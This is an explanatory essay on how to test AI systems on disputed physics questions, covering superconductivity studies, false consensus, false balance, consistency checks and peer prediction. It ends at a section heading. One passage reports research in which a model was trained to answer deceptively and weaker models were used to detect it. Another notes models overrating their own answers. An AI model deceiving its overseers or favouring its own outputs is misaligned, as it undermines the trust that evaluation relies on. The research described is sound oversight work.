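Physicists who disagree about an answer can often agree on what the dispute is about. One physicist might think that magnetism holds the electron pairs together in a high-temperature superconductor, while another favours crystal vibrations. Both could check whether an AI system mentions both explanations, describes the evidence for each fairly, and gives each view its proper standing, for instance by not treating an idea as a serious contender when most of the field has dropped it.

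The tester then only needs to know what physicists think holds the pairs together, and why they think so. That is easier to find out than what actually holds them together, although specialists may still disagree about whether a rival theory is a minority view or has been abandoned.

### Twelve experts and 67 questions

Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems this way on the cuprates, the copper-based superconductors. Their study, *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. A panel of twelve specialists recommended 15 review articles. The researchers collected the papers those articles cite, added 28 newer ones, and used a language model to pick out the experimental papers, which left 1,726.

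The panel also wrote 67 questions. Some have widely accepted answers, such as at what doping the electrons in one cuprate rearrange themselves. Doping is roughly how much charge chemists have added to or removed from the material. Other questions are disputed, such as what evidence supports a quantum critical point in the cuprates, a doping at which the material would change from one kind of order to another even at absolute zero. Some physicists think such a point explains much of the cuprates' strange behaviour.

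Six systems answered the questions. ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 could search the web. The other two, NotebookLM and a custom system, could use only the 1,726 papers. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies. The custom system looked up relevant passages and had a small Gemini model write an answer from them.

Nine of the experts graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 2 for good, 1 for ok and 0 for bad on each of these qualities:

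| Quality | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Balanced perspective | Gives several perspectives when the field disagrees |
| Factually comprehensive | Leaves out no known experimental facts |
| Succinctness | Stays brief and clear, without repetition |
| Supported by evidence | Relies on trustworthy experiments and cites them |

A grader can apply most of this rubric without deciding which theory is right. The exception is the word "trustworthy", since the two sides of a dispute may trust different experiments.

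NotebookLM scored highest for balance, completeness and evidence. Guo and colleagues concluded that systems restricted to the curated papers generally did better than those that searched the web.

The experts were surprised by how competent many answers were, but they kept finding the same faults. The systems presented speculation as consensus, in an authoritative tone that could mislead a newcomer. They also missed evidence that didn't use the question's wording. For example, the panel had listed ten kinds of evidence for a quantum critical point, but the best answers covered only a few of them and missed relevant papers in the collection that didn't mention quantum critical points explicitly.

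Systems also presented superseded claims as current. When asked about the symmetry of the electron pairs, NotebookLM correctly answered that most evidence favours d-wave pairing, in which the strength of the pairing depends on direction. But it also listed s-wave pairing, which is about equally strong in every direction, as a live possibility for one group of cuprates. Early experiments had suggested this, but later ones overturned it. The answer included some contrary evidence but left out that researchers had since abandoned that view, although the later papers were in NotebookLM's collection. It also cited neutron scattering as evidence about the symmetry of the pairs, which neutron scattering cannot measure.

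### Was it the papers or the instructions?

NotebookLM may have scored well for balance partly because the researchers told it to summarise the "major different perspectives". They also told the custom system to provide different points of view, but they describe no such instruction for the four systems that searched the web.

The custom system's results also make it harder to attribute better scores to the curated papers. It used the same collection as NotebookLM but didn't score clearly higher than Gemini or ChatGPT for balance. If the custom system and Gemini were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 54% of the time. For ChatGPT, the figure is 7%. The custom system's completeness scores were not clearly different from those of any of the four web-based systems.

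On evidence, the custom system probably did worse than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. NotebookLM came first, and the statistical tests separate it far more sharply from the custom system than from those three. Since the experts graded all six systems on the same questions, the custom system must have been further behind NotebookLM than the three were. The study therefore shows that NotebookLM, with a curated library and tailored instructions, beat the other five systems, but not that a curated library is enough on its own.

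In *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Google's own account of the study, Venugopalan and Kim (2026) rank the custom system second overall. They also call NotebookLM the least succinct of the six, but according to the paper it was slightly more succinct than the others.

The scores are also out of date, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They collected the answers in December 2024, and by the time they wrote the paper, several of the experts had noticed better text from newer models. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with those models.

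### A similar test with newer models

The closest thing to a repeat is in meteorology. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had three AI tools each write a literature review from 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, which is associated with severe storms in western Europe. Meteorologists use the term in two ways, for a stream of warm, dry air and for the whole weather pattern around it. The tools were Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and NotebookLM. Two experts graded the reviews without knowing which tool had written which.

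All three tools overstated how much meteorologists agreed, even though their instructions were not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. NotebookLM described the agreement as "absolute consensus".

In a separate task, the tools rated how important the plume was to each article. They recognised all 18 articles that discuss it in depth. But of the 84 that mention it only in passing, Codex counted 79% as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A tool that makes this mistake will overestimate how many scientists have examined an idea, because authors often mention ideas they haven't studied.

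One review described the plume as moist, which contradicts the original definition. Several of the articles contain the same mistake, so a grader who only compared the review with the literature could have accepted it.

The two experts also graded very differently. The one who had led an earlier, human-written review of the same articles gave Claude Code an average of 4.32 out of 5 and Codex 3.34. The other gave Claude Code 2.82 and Codex 2.92. Graders can evidently disagree about a description even when they don't have to decide who is right. The test covered a single topic in another science, so we can't infer from it how today's models would do on superconductivity, but it shows that newer models can still exaggerate agreement when told not to.

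### False balance

A description can also exaggerate disagreement by presenting two positions as if they had similar support when they don't, which is called false balance. NotebookLM's treatment of s-wave pairing is a mild case, because it revived a view that the evidence had already ruled out. The experts in Guo and colleagues' study liked how NotebookLM presented competing views but thought it sometimes did so too much.

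A rubric that rewards several perspectives can encourage systems to invent disputes. A system that lists three views whatever the question will do well on disputed questions, and a tester who asks only those will never notice the habit. The test should therefore include settled questions, on which a good answer gives one view and says that the field accepts it. The superconductivity panel included some, but the published scores are averages over all the questions, so readers can't tell whether any system invented disputes.

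*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether a sceptical user could push three open models into false balance on topics where scientists do agree. The models did not move towards false balance, but one seems to have avoided it only because it did not detect the user's scepticism.

False balance and false consensus both misstate how much support a view has among researchers, and an instruction that reduces one can easily increase the other. A system told to include more viewpoints may stop overstating agreement but start presenting abandoned theories as serious ones. A grader can catch both errors by asking the system to label each view as the majority view, a serious minority view or an abandoned one, and then grading the labels separately from the number of views.

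### Mapping opinion across 5,446 papers

An expert panel can grade only a few hundred answers. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He et al., 2026) used language models to estimate the standing of competing theories from thousands of papers.

The researchers found 179,538 publications about superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms, including crystal vibrations, two kinds of magnetic fluctuation and waves of electric charge. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored each abstract's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive), guided by about 25 examples that experts had scored. It found some support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

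The three most common mechanisms were crystal vibrations, strong interactions among electrons, and antiferromagnetic fluctuations, in which neighbouring electron spins tend to point in opposite directions. The collection covers every kind of superconductor, but more of its papers are about cuprates than about any other family. Cheng and colleagues also analysed each family separately, so that opinions about cuprates wouldn't look like opinions about superconductors in general.

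They then adjusted the scores to reflect each paper's influence and methods. The formula for a paper's adjusted support for a mechanism is

*O*\* = *Z* × *O* × *C* × average of e^(−0.05 × (2026 − *t*))

*O* is the original score from 0 to 5, and *C* is the number of times other papers have cited this one. The average is over the paper's methods, and *t* is the year physicists introduced each method. *Z* is a constant that rescales all the results, so it doesn't affect comparisons between papers. The last factor halves about every 14 years. A method from 2006 counts for e^(−1), or 0.368, and a method from 1986 for e^(−2), or 0.135.

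Suppose one paper argues strongly for magnetism using two methods, one from 1986 and one from 2006. A second paper uses only the 1986 method and gives weak support to crystal vibrations, but it has ten times as many citations.

| | Magnetism paper | Vibrations paper |
|---|---|---|
| Original support | 5 | 2 |
| Average method factor | 0.252 | 0.135 |
| Support × method factor | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| Citations | 60 | 600 |
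| Adjusted support (without *Z*) | 75 | 162 |

Before multiplying by citations, the magnetism paper counts more than four times as much as the vibrations paper. Multiplying by citations gives the vibrations paper more than twice the weight of the magnetism paper. The vibrations paper would overtake the magnetism paper at about 280 citations.

The reversal would be reasonable if most of the 600 citing papers had accepted the argument for vibrations. But the vibrations paper would get the same 162 if 500 of them had cited it to say it was wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a supportive citation from a critical one. Citations also count twice, because the researchers had already used them to choose the papers.

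The scoring scale creates a similar problem, since it has no value for opposition. A paper that refutes a mechanism should presumably get 0, the same as a paper that never mentions it. A mechanism with 100 papers for it and 100 against would then look the same as one with 100 for it and none against.

The formula moved support away from crystal vibrations as the explanation for superconductors made of a single element, such as lead or mercury. Physicists have long accepted that vibrations hold the electron pairs together in these ordinary superconductors. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the adjustment can reveal emerging reinterpretations, but this shift could easily be a side effect of the weights. A few heavily cited papers might be enough to cause it.

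### Stable output can still be wrong

Cheng and colleagues checked their results by rewording the instructions and the abstracts, changing the amount of randomness in the model's output, and trying other models. The scores changed little, and the researchers concluded that the method extracts reliable scientific knowledge.

The test used just 50 papers, drawn at random from about 18,000. Only 30% of the 18,000 support any mechanism, so the sample would contain about 15 that do. These papers support an average of 1.8 mechanisms each, which makes about 27 scores above zero, or an average of three for each of the nine mechanisms.

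All five models in the comparison came from OpenAI and used the same kind of expert examples. If they shared an error, such as treating any mention of vibrations as support for vibrations, their answers would match but be wrong. Even so, switching models changed the results more than any other check did. A stricter test would include models from other companies. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar scores on standard tests can disagree enough to change the conclusions of a scientific study.

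Even agreement between unrelated models would not prove them right. Lu (2026) makes this point about a simpler task in *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*. Lu had a language model collect the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, then had two other models check 500 of the records against the original papers. The two checkers disagreed on whether to accept a record in only 20 cases, but Lu calls their agreement "a fact about the two models and not a guarantee about the records".

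Lu's database stores the sentence from which each value came, so a reader can look for mistakes. One record listed a material as superconducting at 6.5 degrees above absolute zero, but according to the stored sentence, films of the material were *not* superconducting down to that temperature. A map of opinion could contain the same kind of error, such as recording a paper's rejection of a theory as support. If the map also stored a sentence for every score, physicists could check a random sample.

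Physicists could also score a few hundred abstracts without seeing the model's scores, and then compare the two sets. This would measure the model's accuracy, at least as far as the physicists agreed with each other. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* describes a comparison of this kind, using conflicting evidence on whether a particular microbe causes cancer. The test covered only that one suspected link, and the paper notes that a model's prior knowledge might affect its judgement of others.

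### Much-published views

An accurate map of papers could still misrepresent what physicists think, because some groups publish more than others. In a field of 100 physicists, for example, 20 might favour theory A and write ten papers each, while the other 80 favour theory B and write two each. Theory A would then account for 200 of the 360 papers, or 56%, but have the support of only 20% of the physicists. Counting citations could widen the gap if supporters of A mostly cite each other.

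A language model that answers without looking anything up may have a similar bias, and may also lean towards the answer the field expects. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested this with sets of invented findings that could not all be true. One explanation fitted more of the findings, while another fitted fewer but was closer to what biologists would expect. When the findings were bare logical statements, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the better-supported explanation in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the same findings were written as reports from different laboratories, Claude often chose the expected explanation instead, while GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected.

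This bias would be hard to detect in a description of a real dispute. If a system summarizes ten conflicting experiments as mostly supporting the standard view, a grader who holds that view may not check whether they do.

### Comparing a system's figures with a survey

A tester can check more directly how well the system judges each view's standing by asking it what share of physicists hold that view and comparing its answer with a survey. The tester should give the system the survey's exact wording, options, date and population. The population matters because people at a conference on black holes may answer differently from readers of a magazine.

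The shares of respondents in this example come from *Nature*'s survey of quantum physicists, but the system's answers are invented. The last column shows what the shares would be if respondents were divided equally among the five rows.

| Interpretation | Survey | System | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | 50% | 20% |
| Quantum theory describes what people know | 17% | 10% | 20% |
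| Many worlds | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Pilot wave | 7% | 5% | 20% |
| Any other response | 25% | 15% | 20% |

To get a single error figure, the tester adds up the differences from the survey, ignoring their signs, and halves the total. The system's differences are 14, 7, 5, 2 and 10, so its error is 19 percentage points, meaning it put 19% of the respondents in the wrong row. Someone who knew nothing about the field could give every row an equal share and have an error of 21 points, so the system did only slightly better than that. It did name the most popular interpretation, so a grader who checked only that would have rated it well.

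The survey has errors, partly because so few of the people *Nature* contacted replied. Surveys of different groups can also give different results, as they did on whether gravity is quantum, so a system shouldn't lose marks for an answer between two surveys' results unless the question specified the group. The system may also have seen the published results in training, in which case a low error only shows that it memorized them. A tester could avoid this by collecting the system's estimates before a new survey comes out.

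Superconductivity researchers could run such a survey with Cheng and colleagues' nine mechanisms as the options. If the share of respondents choosing each mechanism differed greatly from the map, physicists would learn how much the map reflects publishing habits. The survey would not show which mechanism is correct, and Cheng and colleagues say the same about their map. They add that even they would find it very hard to agree fully on how to interpret the literature.

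A tester can therefore grade a system on how faithfully it describes the opinions in a dispute, but should report that grade separately from any judgement of the system's verdict. In Berkeley in 1991, a faithful account of the argument over curves would have included both numbers, which group produced each, and how each group calculated its own. Both groups could have given that account full marks even while the mathematicians' program still contained the error.

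## What can be checked without an answer key?

The mathematicians in the 1991 dispute over curves found their mistake by rechecking their program, without being given the correct answer. Testers can similarly look for errors in an AI system's work by checking whether an answer breaks a rule that every correct answer must obey, whether several answers contradict each other, or whether one grader's reports help predict another's. They can also give the system unsolved questions and ask experts to examine its answers.

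### Physical and mathematical checks

Physicists usually start with the easiest checks, such as the symmetries and limiting cases that exposed wrong answers in the physics benchmarks. They also check that the units match. If a formula passes, someone recalculates it by another method or looks for a proof. The easy checks miss many errors. In the rope problem that Ansari and colleagues discuss, the units rule out a tension of *P*², because a force can't equal the square of a force, but they allow *P*/5 as well as the correct *P*/(3√6).

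Physicists used several of these checks on a formula that OpenAI's models produced in early 2026. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) is about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a number called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely a collision is to have a particular outcome. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, which describes how it spins relative to its direction of motion. If exactly one gluon has minus helicity, a textbook argument gives an amplitude of zero at tree level (a calculation that uses only the simplest diagrams).

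The textbook argument that the amplitude is zero relies on choosing a convenient reference direction. That choice involves dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, called "half-collinear". The argument then fails, and the amplitude need not be zero. This alignment doesn't allow a nonzero amplitude in ordinary spacetime, but it does in Klein space, a mathematical variant with two dimensions of space and two of time.

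Strominger, who gave string theory its report card, had been working on gluon amplitudes with Alfredo Guevara and David Skinner. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Guevara had found an extremely complicated expression for the amplitudes that neither the group nor an earlier version of ChatGPT could simplify. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the physicists worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon expression alone had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these expressions to short products for the case where one gluon decays into all the others, noticed a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the solution and writing it up.

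The models contributed the simplification, the general formula and the proof. The physicists chose the problem, suspected that the textbook answer was wrong, and supplied the examples from which GPT-5.2 Pro generalised. This account comes from the people involved, and two of the five authors work for OpenAI, but others can check the formula for themselves.

### Checking the four-gluon case

With four gluons, a reader can do part of the check by hand. Once the gluons line up, a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) describes what remains of each one's momentum, and the four pairs must add up to zero. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the sign (+1 or −1) of *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ. Apart from some standard factors, direct calculation gives the amplitude

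½(*s*₂₃*s*₄₁ + *s*₁₂*s*₃₄)

and GPT-5.2 Pro's shorter version is

¼(*s*₁₂ + *s*₂₃)(*s*₃₄ + *s*₄₁)

The shorter version applies only when gluon 1 decays into the others, which means that some straight line through (0, 0) has gluon 1's pair on one side and the other three pairs on the other. Here is one case that meets this condition and one that doesn't:

| | Decay of gluon 1 | Not a decay of gluon 1 |
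|---|---|---|
| Gluon 1 | (−4, −3) | (0, −1) |
| Gluon 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gluon 3 | (1, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Gluon 4 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| *s*₁₂, *s*₂₃, *s*₃₄, *s*₄₁ | −, −, +, + | −, +, +, − |
| Direct calculation | −1 | −1 |
| Shorter version | −1 | 0 |

The two versions agree for the decay. In the other case, gluons 1 and 3 have the same pair, so no line can separate them, and the shorter version gives the wrong answer.

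If an AI system had claimed that the shorter version was always right, a standard check on a known limit would have missed the mistake, although the second column of the table disproves the claim. According to Weinberg's soft theorem, as gluon 4's energy shrinks to zero, the amplitude must become ½(*s*₃₄ + *s*₄₁) times the three-gluon amplitude, which is *s*₁₂. When just three pairs add up to zero, *s*₁₂ always equals *s*₂₃, so both versions give the required result.

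Examples can't establish a formula for every number of gluons, so Guevara and colleagues proved it with the Berends–Giele recursion. This standard method builds the amplitude for many gluons out of smaller groups and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. When one gluon decays into the rest, the only grouping that contributes is the one that leaves each of the other gluons on its own, and that term equals the proposed formula. The physicists checked this by hand, and also confirmed that the formula obeys the soft theorem and several symmetry relations.

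### What these checks can miss

A second calculation can repeat the first one's mistaken assumption. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, explain that another standard method, BCFW recursion, can't find these amplitudes because it discards the terms that produce them. A tester who relied on it would have kept the old answer of zero and rejected the correct formula.

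Brandhuber and colleagues extended the gluon result to a more symmetric theory, and their version gives the known answer for three particles. They did most of the calculations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed all of them themselves. Their work offers some outside support for the formula, but they started from the published result and did not rederive it.

The formula follows from the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which string theorists and their critics both use, so physicists could accept it without agreeing about quantum gravity. It doesn't predict a new process in a particle collider, since the amplitude is still zero in ordinary spacetime. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the result to gravitons, and physicists can check that calculation too without deciding whether string theory is the right theory of gravity.

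None of this shows how important the formula is. Guevara and colleagues write that its role in the theory remains to be understood. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, calls the result genuinely new but asks how far the method generalises. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, whom OpenAI quotes, had long suspected that computers could take over the search for simple formulas, and he thinks this problem suits AI especially well. The problem came with worked examples to generalise from and a recursion to test the guess against, and many research problems have neither.

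OpenAI describes the proof as formal, but the published version is an ordinary written argument. If someone translated it into Lean, a computer could catch errors that a reader might miss. It could verify that the formula solves the recursion, but not that the recursion correctly describes gluons, because a physicist would have to supply that as an assumption.

A proof checker can also certify the wrong theorem, so someone who knows the field has to read the definitions. Suppose a system gave a Lean proof that there are infinitely many Calabi–Yau threefolds, but its definition left out the Kähler condition. Every step could be valid, yet the proof would only repeat what Hashimoto and Sano had already shown.

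### Answers that have to fit together

A tester can compare a system's answers with each other even when nobody knows which of them are right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to forecasts, among other things. The tester writes groups of questions whose answers must obey a rule, asks the questions separately, and looks for answers that break it. For example, the probability that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they won't must add up to 1. Similarly, a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year can't be lower than the forecast for an earlier year.

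*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) has a longer list of rules, including some for conditional probabilities, which are probabilities that assume something else is true. Several of the rules from the two papers carry over easily to disputed physics:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities that the number of Calabi–Yau threefold types is finite and that it is infinite must add up to 1. |
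| Paraphrase | "String theory describes nature" and "Nature works as string theory says" should get the same probability. |
| Consequence | If string theory is right, gravity is quantum, so "gravity is quantum" must be at least as probable as "string theory is right". |
| Monotonicity | Someone is at least as likely to have detected proton decay by 2060 as by 2040. |

Conditional probabilities can expose contradictions that are harder to see. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.30 that string theory describes nature, 0.95 that supersymmetry exists if string theory does describe nature, and 0.20 that supersymmetry exists. Each number might look reasonable by itself. But supersymmetry could exist with string theory right or with string theory wrong, so its total probability must be

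0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × *r* = 0.285 + 0.70*r*

where *r* is the probability of supersymmetry if string theory is wrong. Even if *r* is zero, the total is 0.285, so 0.20 is too low.

A trader could make a certain profit from this mistake. By its own figures, the system should pay up to $28.50 for a ticket worth $100 if string theory and supersymmetry are both right. It should also sell, for $20, a ticket worth $100 if supersymmetry is right, whether or not string theory is. A trader who sells the system the first ticket and buys the second starts with $8.50. Whenever the trader has to pay out on the first ticket, the second pays the trader the same amount, so the trader always keeps at least $8.50.

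The tester now knows that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one. The system could remove the conflict by raising the 0.20 to 0.285, lowering the 0.95 to about 0.67, or lowering the 0.30 to about 0.21. The problem could also be the wording. If the system took "supersymmetry exists" to mean that an accelerator will find it, while the tester meant that it exists at any energy, the answers may not conflict.

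Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Here are the original answers alongside those of two other invented systems:

| | Original | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| String theory describes nature | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Supersymmetry exists, if string theory does describe nature | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Supersymmetry exists | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Range allowed for the last answer | 0.285 to 0.985 | 0.9405 to 0.9505 | 0.0095 to 0.9995 |
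| Consistent? | No | Yes | Yes |

The enthusiast and the sceptic give almost opposite verdicts on string theory, and both pass the checks. A system that knew nothing could satisfy the negation and paraphrase rules by answering 0.5 to every question. Developers could also train a system to keep its probabilities consistent without improving its physics.

### Scoring graders without knowing who is right

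Peer prediction scores people or AI systems that report on the same thing by how much each one's report helps to predict another's. The idea is that two people who look carefully at the same derivation will tend to notice the same faults, while a person who guesses will not.

Suppose half the derivations in a field are valid, and Alice and Bob each judge them correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Before hearing from Alice, an observer gives a 50% chance that Bob will call a derivation valid. If Alice calls it valid, that chance rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because Bob agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong.

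Alice's score is the natural logarithm of the new probability of Bob's actual report minus the logarithm of the old one. If Bob agrees with her, she gets ln(0.68/0.50), or about 0.31, and if he disagrees, she gets ln(0.32/0.50), or about −0.45. The observer takes her reports at face value, so her average score depends on what she does:

| What Alice does | How often Bob agrees | Her average score |
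|---|---|---|
| Reports her honest judgement | 68% | 0.07 |
| Calls everything valid without reading it | 50% | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of her judgement | 32% | −0.21 |

Alice does best by reading the derivation and saying what she thinks, even though the observer never finds out which derivations are valid.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the same scoring to language models. Some models answered questions, and a separate model, which could be much weaker, estimated how likely one model's answer was before and after seeing another's. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subject areas and had known answers, but the researchers used those answers only to measure accuracy, not to compute the scores.

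In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. The probabilities used for scoring came from a model with only 0.135 billion parameters, yet this method worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

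Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest models from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of an AI judge, the judge's ratings were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was more than 100. This is encouraging for testers who have to grade systems more capable than any judge they trust. However, the scores only rank answers against each other, so the best answer in a group may still be wrong.

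The method works less well when several graders share an honest mistake. Suppose Alice and Bob both learned from a textbook with a serious error, and are right only 20% of the time on the derivations it affects. They would agree with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so their scores would be the same as when they were right 80% of the time. Carol, who noticed the error and is right 80% of the time, would agree with Bob on only 32% of these derivations and average −0.21, so the scoring would penalize the best grader of the three.

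Language models are especially likely to share errors because their developers train them on much of the same text. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy if all the participants start with the same expectations, and approximately stable if the pool is large and varied enough. The proofs don't cover models that collude. An honest report can also be mistaken, and adding more models doesn't add much variety if they all learned from the same papers. In the deception tests, all the models answering the questions were copies of one model with different instructions, so the tests measure how well the method detects deception but not how well it detects mistakes the copies share.

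In a related method from *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of answers, including its own. Hiding the names removes one source of favouritism, but a model may still prefer answers that resemble what it would have written. If several models have learned the same wrong solution, they can all rank it first.

### Questions that nobody has answered

A tester can ask a question that has no known answer instead of hiding an answer that someone already knows. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million unanswered questions. Simple rules, such as requiring a question to be at least two years old and to have enough votes, reduced these to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague, easy or impossible to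 answer objectively, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

Since there was no answer key, Nie and colleagues built an automatic screen to reject bad answers before experts spent time on them. The screen had three stages:

1. A language model read the answer, guessed what question it was answering, and compared that with the real question.
2. It looked for factual and logical errors.
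3. It judged whether the answer was correct and complete.

The model repeated each stage three times, and an answer had to pass every time. The researchers tested the reliability of several versions of this screen on difficult questions with known answers. At best, only 40% of the answers a version accepted were right, and that version accepted only about a quarter of the correct answers.

Simpler screens were also biased, with Google's Gemini overrating its own answers and OpenAI's models overrating one another's. The three-stage version largely removed this bias. But the models' rankings varied so much from screen to screen that Nie and colleagues warn against using the screens to build a leaderboard.

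The researchers then ran the screen on several AI systems' answers to the unsolved questions. For 144 of the 500 questions, at least one answer passed. Experts, in some cases the people who had originally asked the questions, were able to check 91 of these and found correct answers to 10. Six of the ten were in mathematics and one was in physics. OpenAI's o3-pro had the most answers pass the screen, 75, but experts confirmed only 4 of the 46 they checked.

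The true success rate among the 144 may be higher than 10 out of 91. Experts can often reject a wrong answer faster than they can confirm a right one, so wrong answers are overrepresented among those checked. A common fault was citing papers that don't exist, which the screen couldn't detect because it didn't look them up. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed 10 solved questions and results for only nine models, so the count is weak evidence of what the newest systems could do.

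An unanswered question isn't necessarily a hard one. Perhaps nobody with the right knowledge has noticed it, or the answer is elsewhere on the internet. A correct answer would still help the person who asked, but it might only show that the system searches well.

UQ also doesn't solve the problem of disputed questions, because its filters are designed to remove them. "Are there finitely many types of Calabi–Yau threefold?" could qualify, but "Does string theory describe nature?" would probably fail its requirement for an objective answer.

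### Derivations, hypotheses and verdicts

How much these methods can show depends on what the system has produced:

| Method | Derivation | New hypothesis | Verdict on a theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and mathematical checks | Can find errors, and a proof can establish the result | Can rule it out if it contradicts known physics | Can test calculations used to support it |
| Consistency checks | Can reveal conflicting results | Can show that it conflicts with the system's other claims | Can show that its probabilities don't fit together |
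| Peer prediction | Can reward careful graders, if their errors are independent | Can reward honest opinions about it, but may penalise a grader who sees its value first | Can reward honest opinions, but not show which side is right |
| Unsolved-question benchmarks | Suitable if experts can check the answer | Suitable only if there is an agreed test | Usually unsuitable |

A derivation is the easiest of the three to assess because evaluators can check every step the system writes down. The gluon formula was new to everyone, but physicists who distrusted it could still check it against the recursion.

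For a new hypothesis, the checks mostly eliminate bad ideas. If a system proposes a new law of gravity, physicists can check whether it gives the observed orbits of the planets and whether its equations contradict each other. Many laws could pass both checks. To choose between them, physicists need to test a prediction on which they differ, and the result may not arrive for years.

A system's verdict on a theory is the hardest output to check without an answer key. Two systems can accept the same calculations, give consistent probabilities and still reach opposite verdicts on string theory. To choose between them, a tester needs a judge, who might first hear the two systems debate.

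## Who should judge when the experts disagree?

The usual judge is a panel of experts, but in a disputed field, whoever picks the panel may also be picking the winner. Suppose two AI systems have each written a paper on quantum gravity, and the field has two camps. Members of camp A give the first paper 8 out of 10 and the second 4, while members of camp B give them 3 and 7. The tester reports the panel's average:

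| Camp A's share of the panel | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 6.1 |

In the first row, for example, the first paper scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. The papers and each camp's scores for them are the same in every row. If *a* is camp A's share of the seats, the first paper scores 3 + 5*a* and the second 7 − 3*a*, so the first paper wins whenever camp A has more than half the seats.

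Recruiting more judges doesn't solve this. Suppose 60% of the field belongs to camp A and the tester picks judges at random. A panel of five will have a camp B majority about 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15% of the time. A very large panel would almost always prefer the first paper, but only because camp A is bigger.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If camp B gave the second paper 9 instead of 7, that paper would win 6.25 to 5.75, even with camp B holding only 45% of the seats. Using the median would remove this incentive, but the majority camp's scores would then become the panel's scores.

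### Ways to limit the panel's influence

The tester can report each camp's scores separately. Readers would then see that the two papers averaging 5.5 had divided the panel, whereas the average alone suggests that everyone found them mediocre. One drawback is that there may be no overall winner. Someone also has to sort the judges into camps, which is awkward when people who share a label disagree about what it means, as supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation do. It may be better to ask each judge in advance how likely string theory is to describe nature, and to publish the answers next to the scores.

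Another option is to ask each camp only whether a paper states that camp's own view fairly. Each camp is the best judge of that, even if the other thinks its view is wrong. The tester should report the lower of the two ratings, because a 9 from one camp and a 3 from the other average to a 6, which hides that one side feels misrepresented. This works for descriptions of a dispute, which is roughly what the superconductivity panel graded, but a paper can describe both sides fairly and still reason badly. A camp may also object to a summary because it includes an accurate but embarrassing fact, so the tester should ask objectors to point to the sentence and say what is wrong with it.

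Finally, the panel can grade only the steps that both camps accept as checkable. Imagine a paper that argues for string theory in three steps:

1. The theory gives the right number of internal states for a certain kind of black hole.
2. The calculation applies to black holes unlike any that astronomers have found.
3. The match still makes it more likely that string theory describes nature.

Both camps could grade steps 1 and 2 and would probably give the same marks. They would grade step 3 by different standards, so the tester leaves it out. The resulting score is fair to both camps, but it doesn't cover step 3, which the paper was written to defend, and a system that stopped after step 2 would get full marks. The method is therefore most useful for rejecting papers with errors that everyone can recognise. The tester can then ask each camp to score the remaining papers separately.

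### How far reviewers agree on ordinary papers

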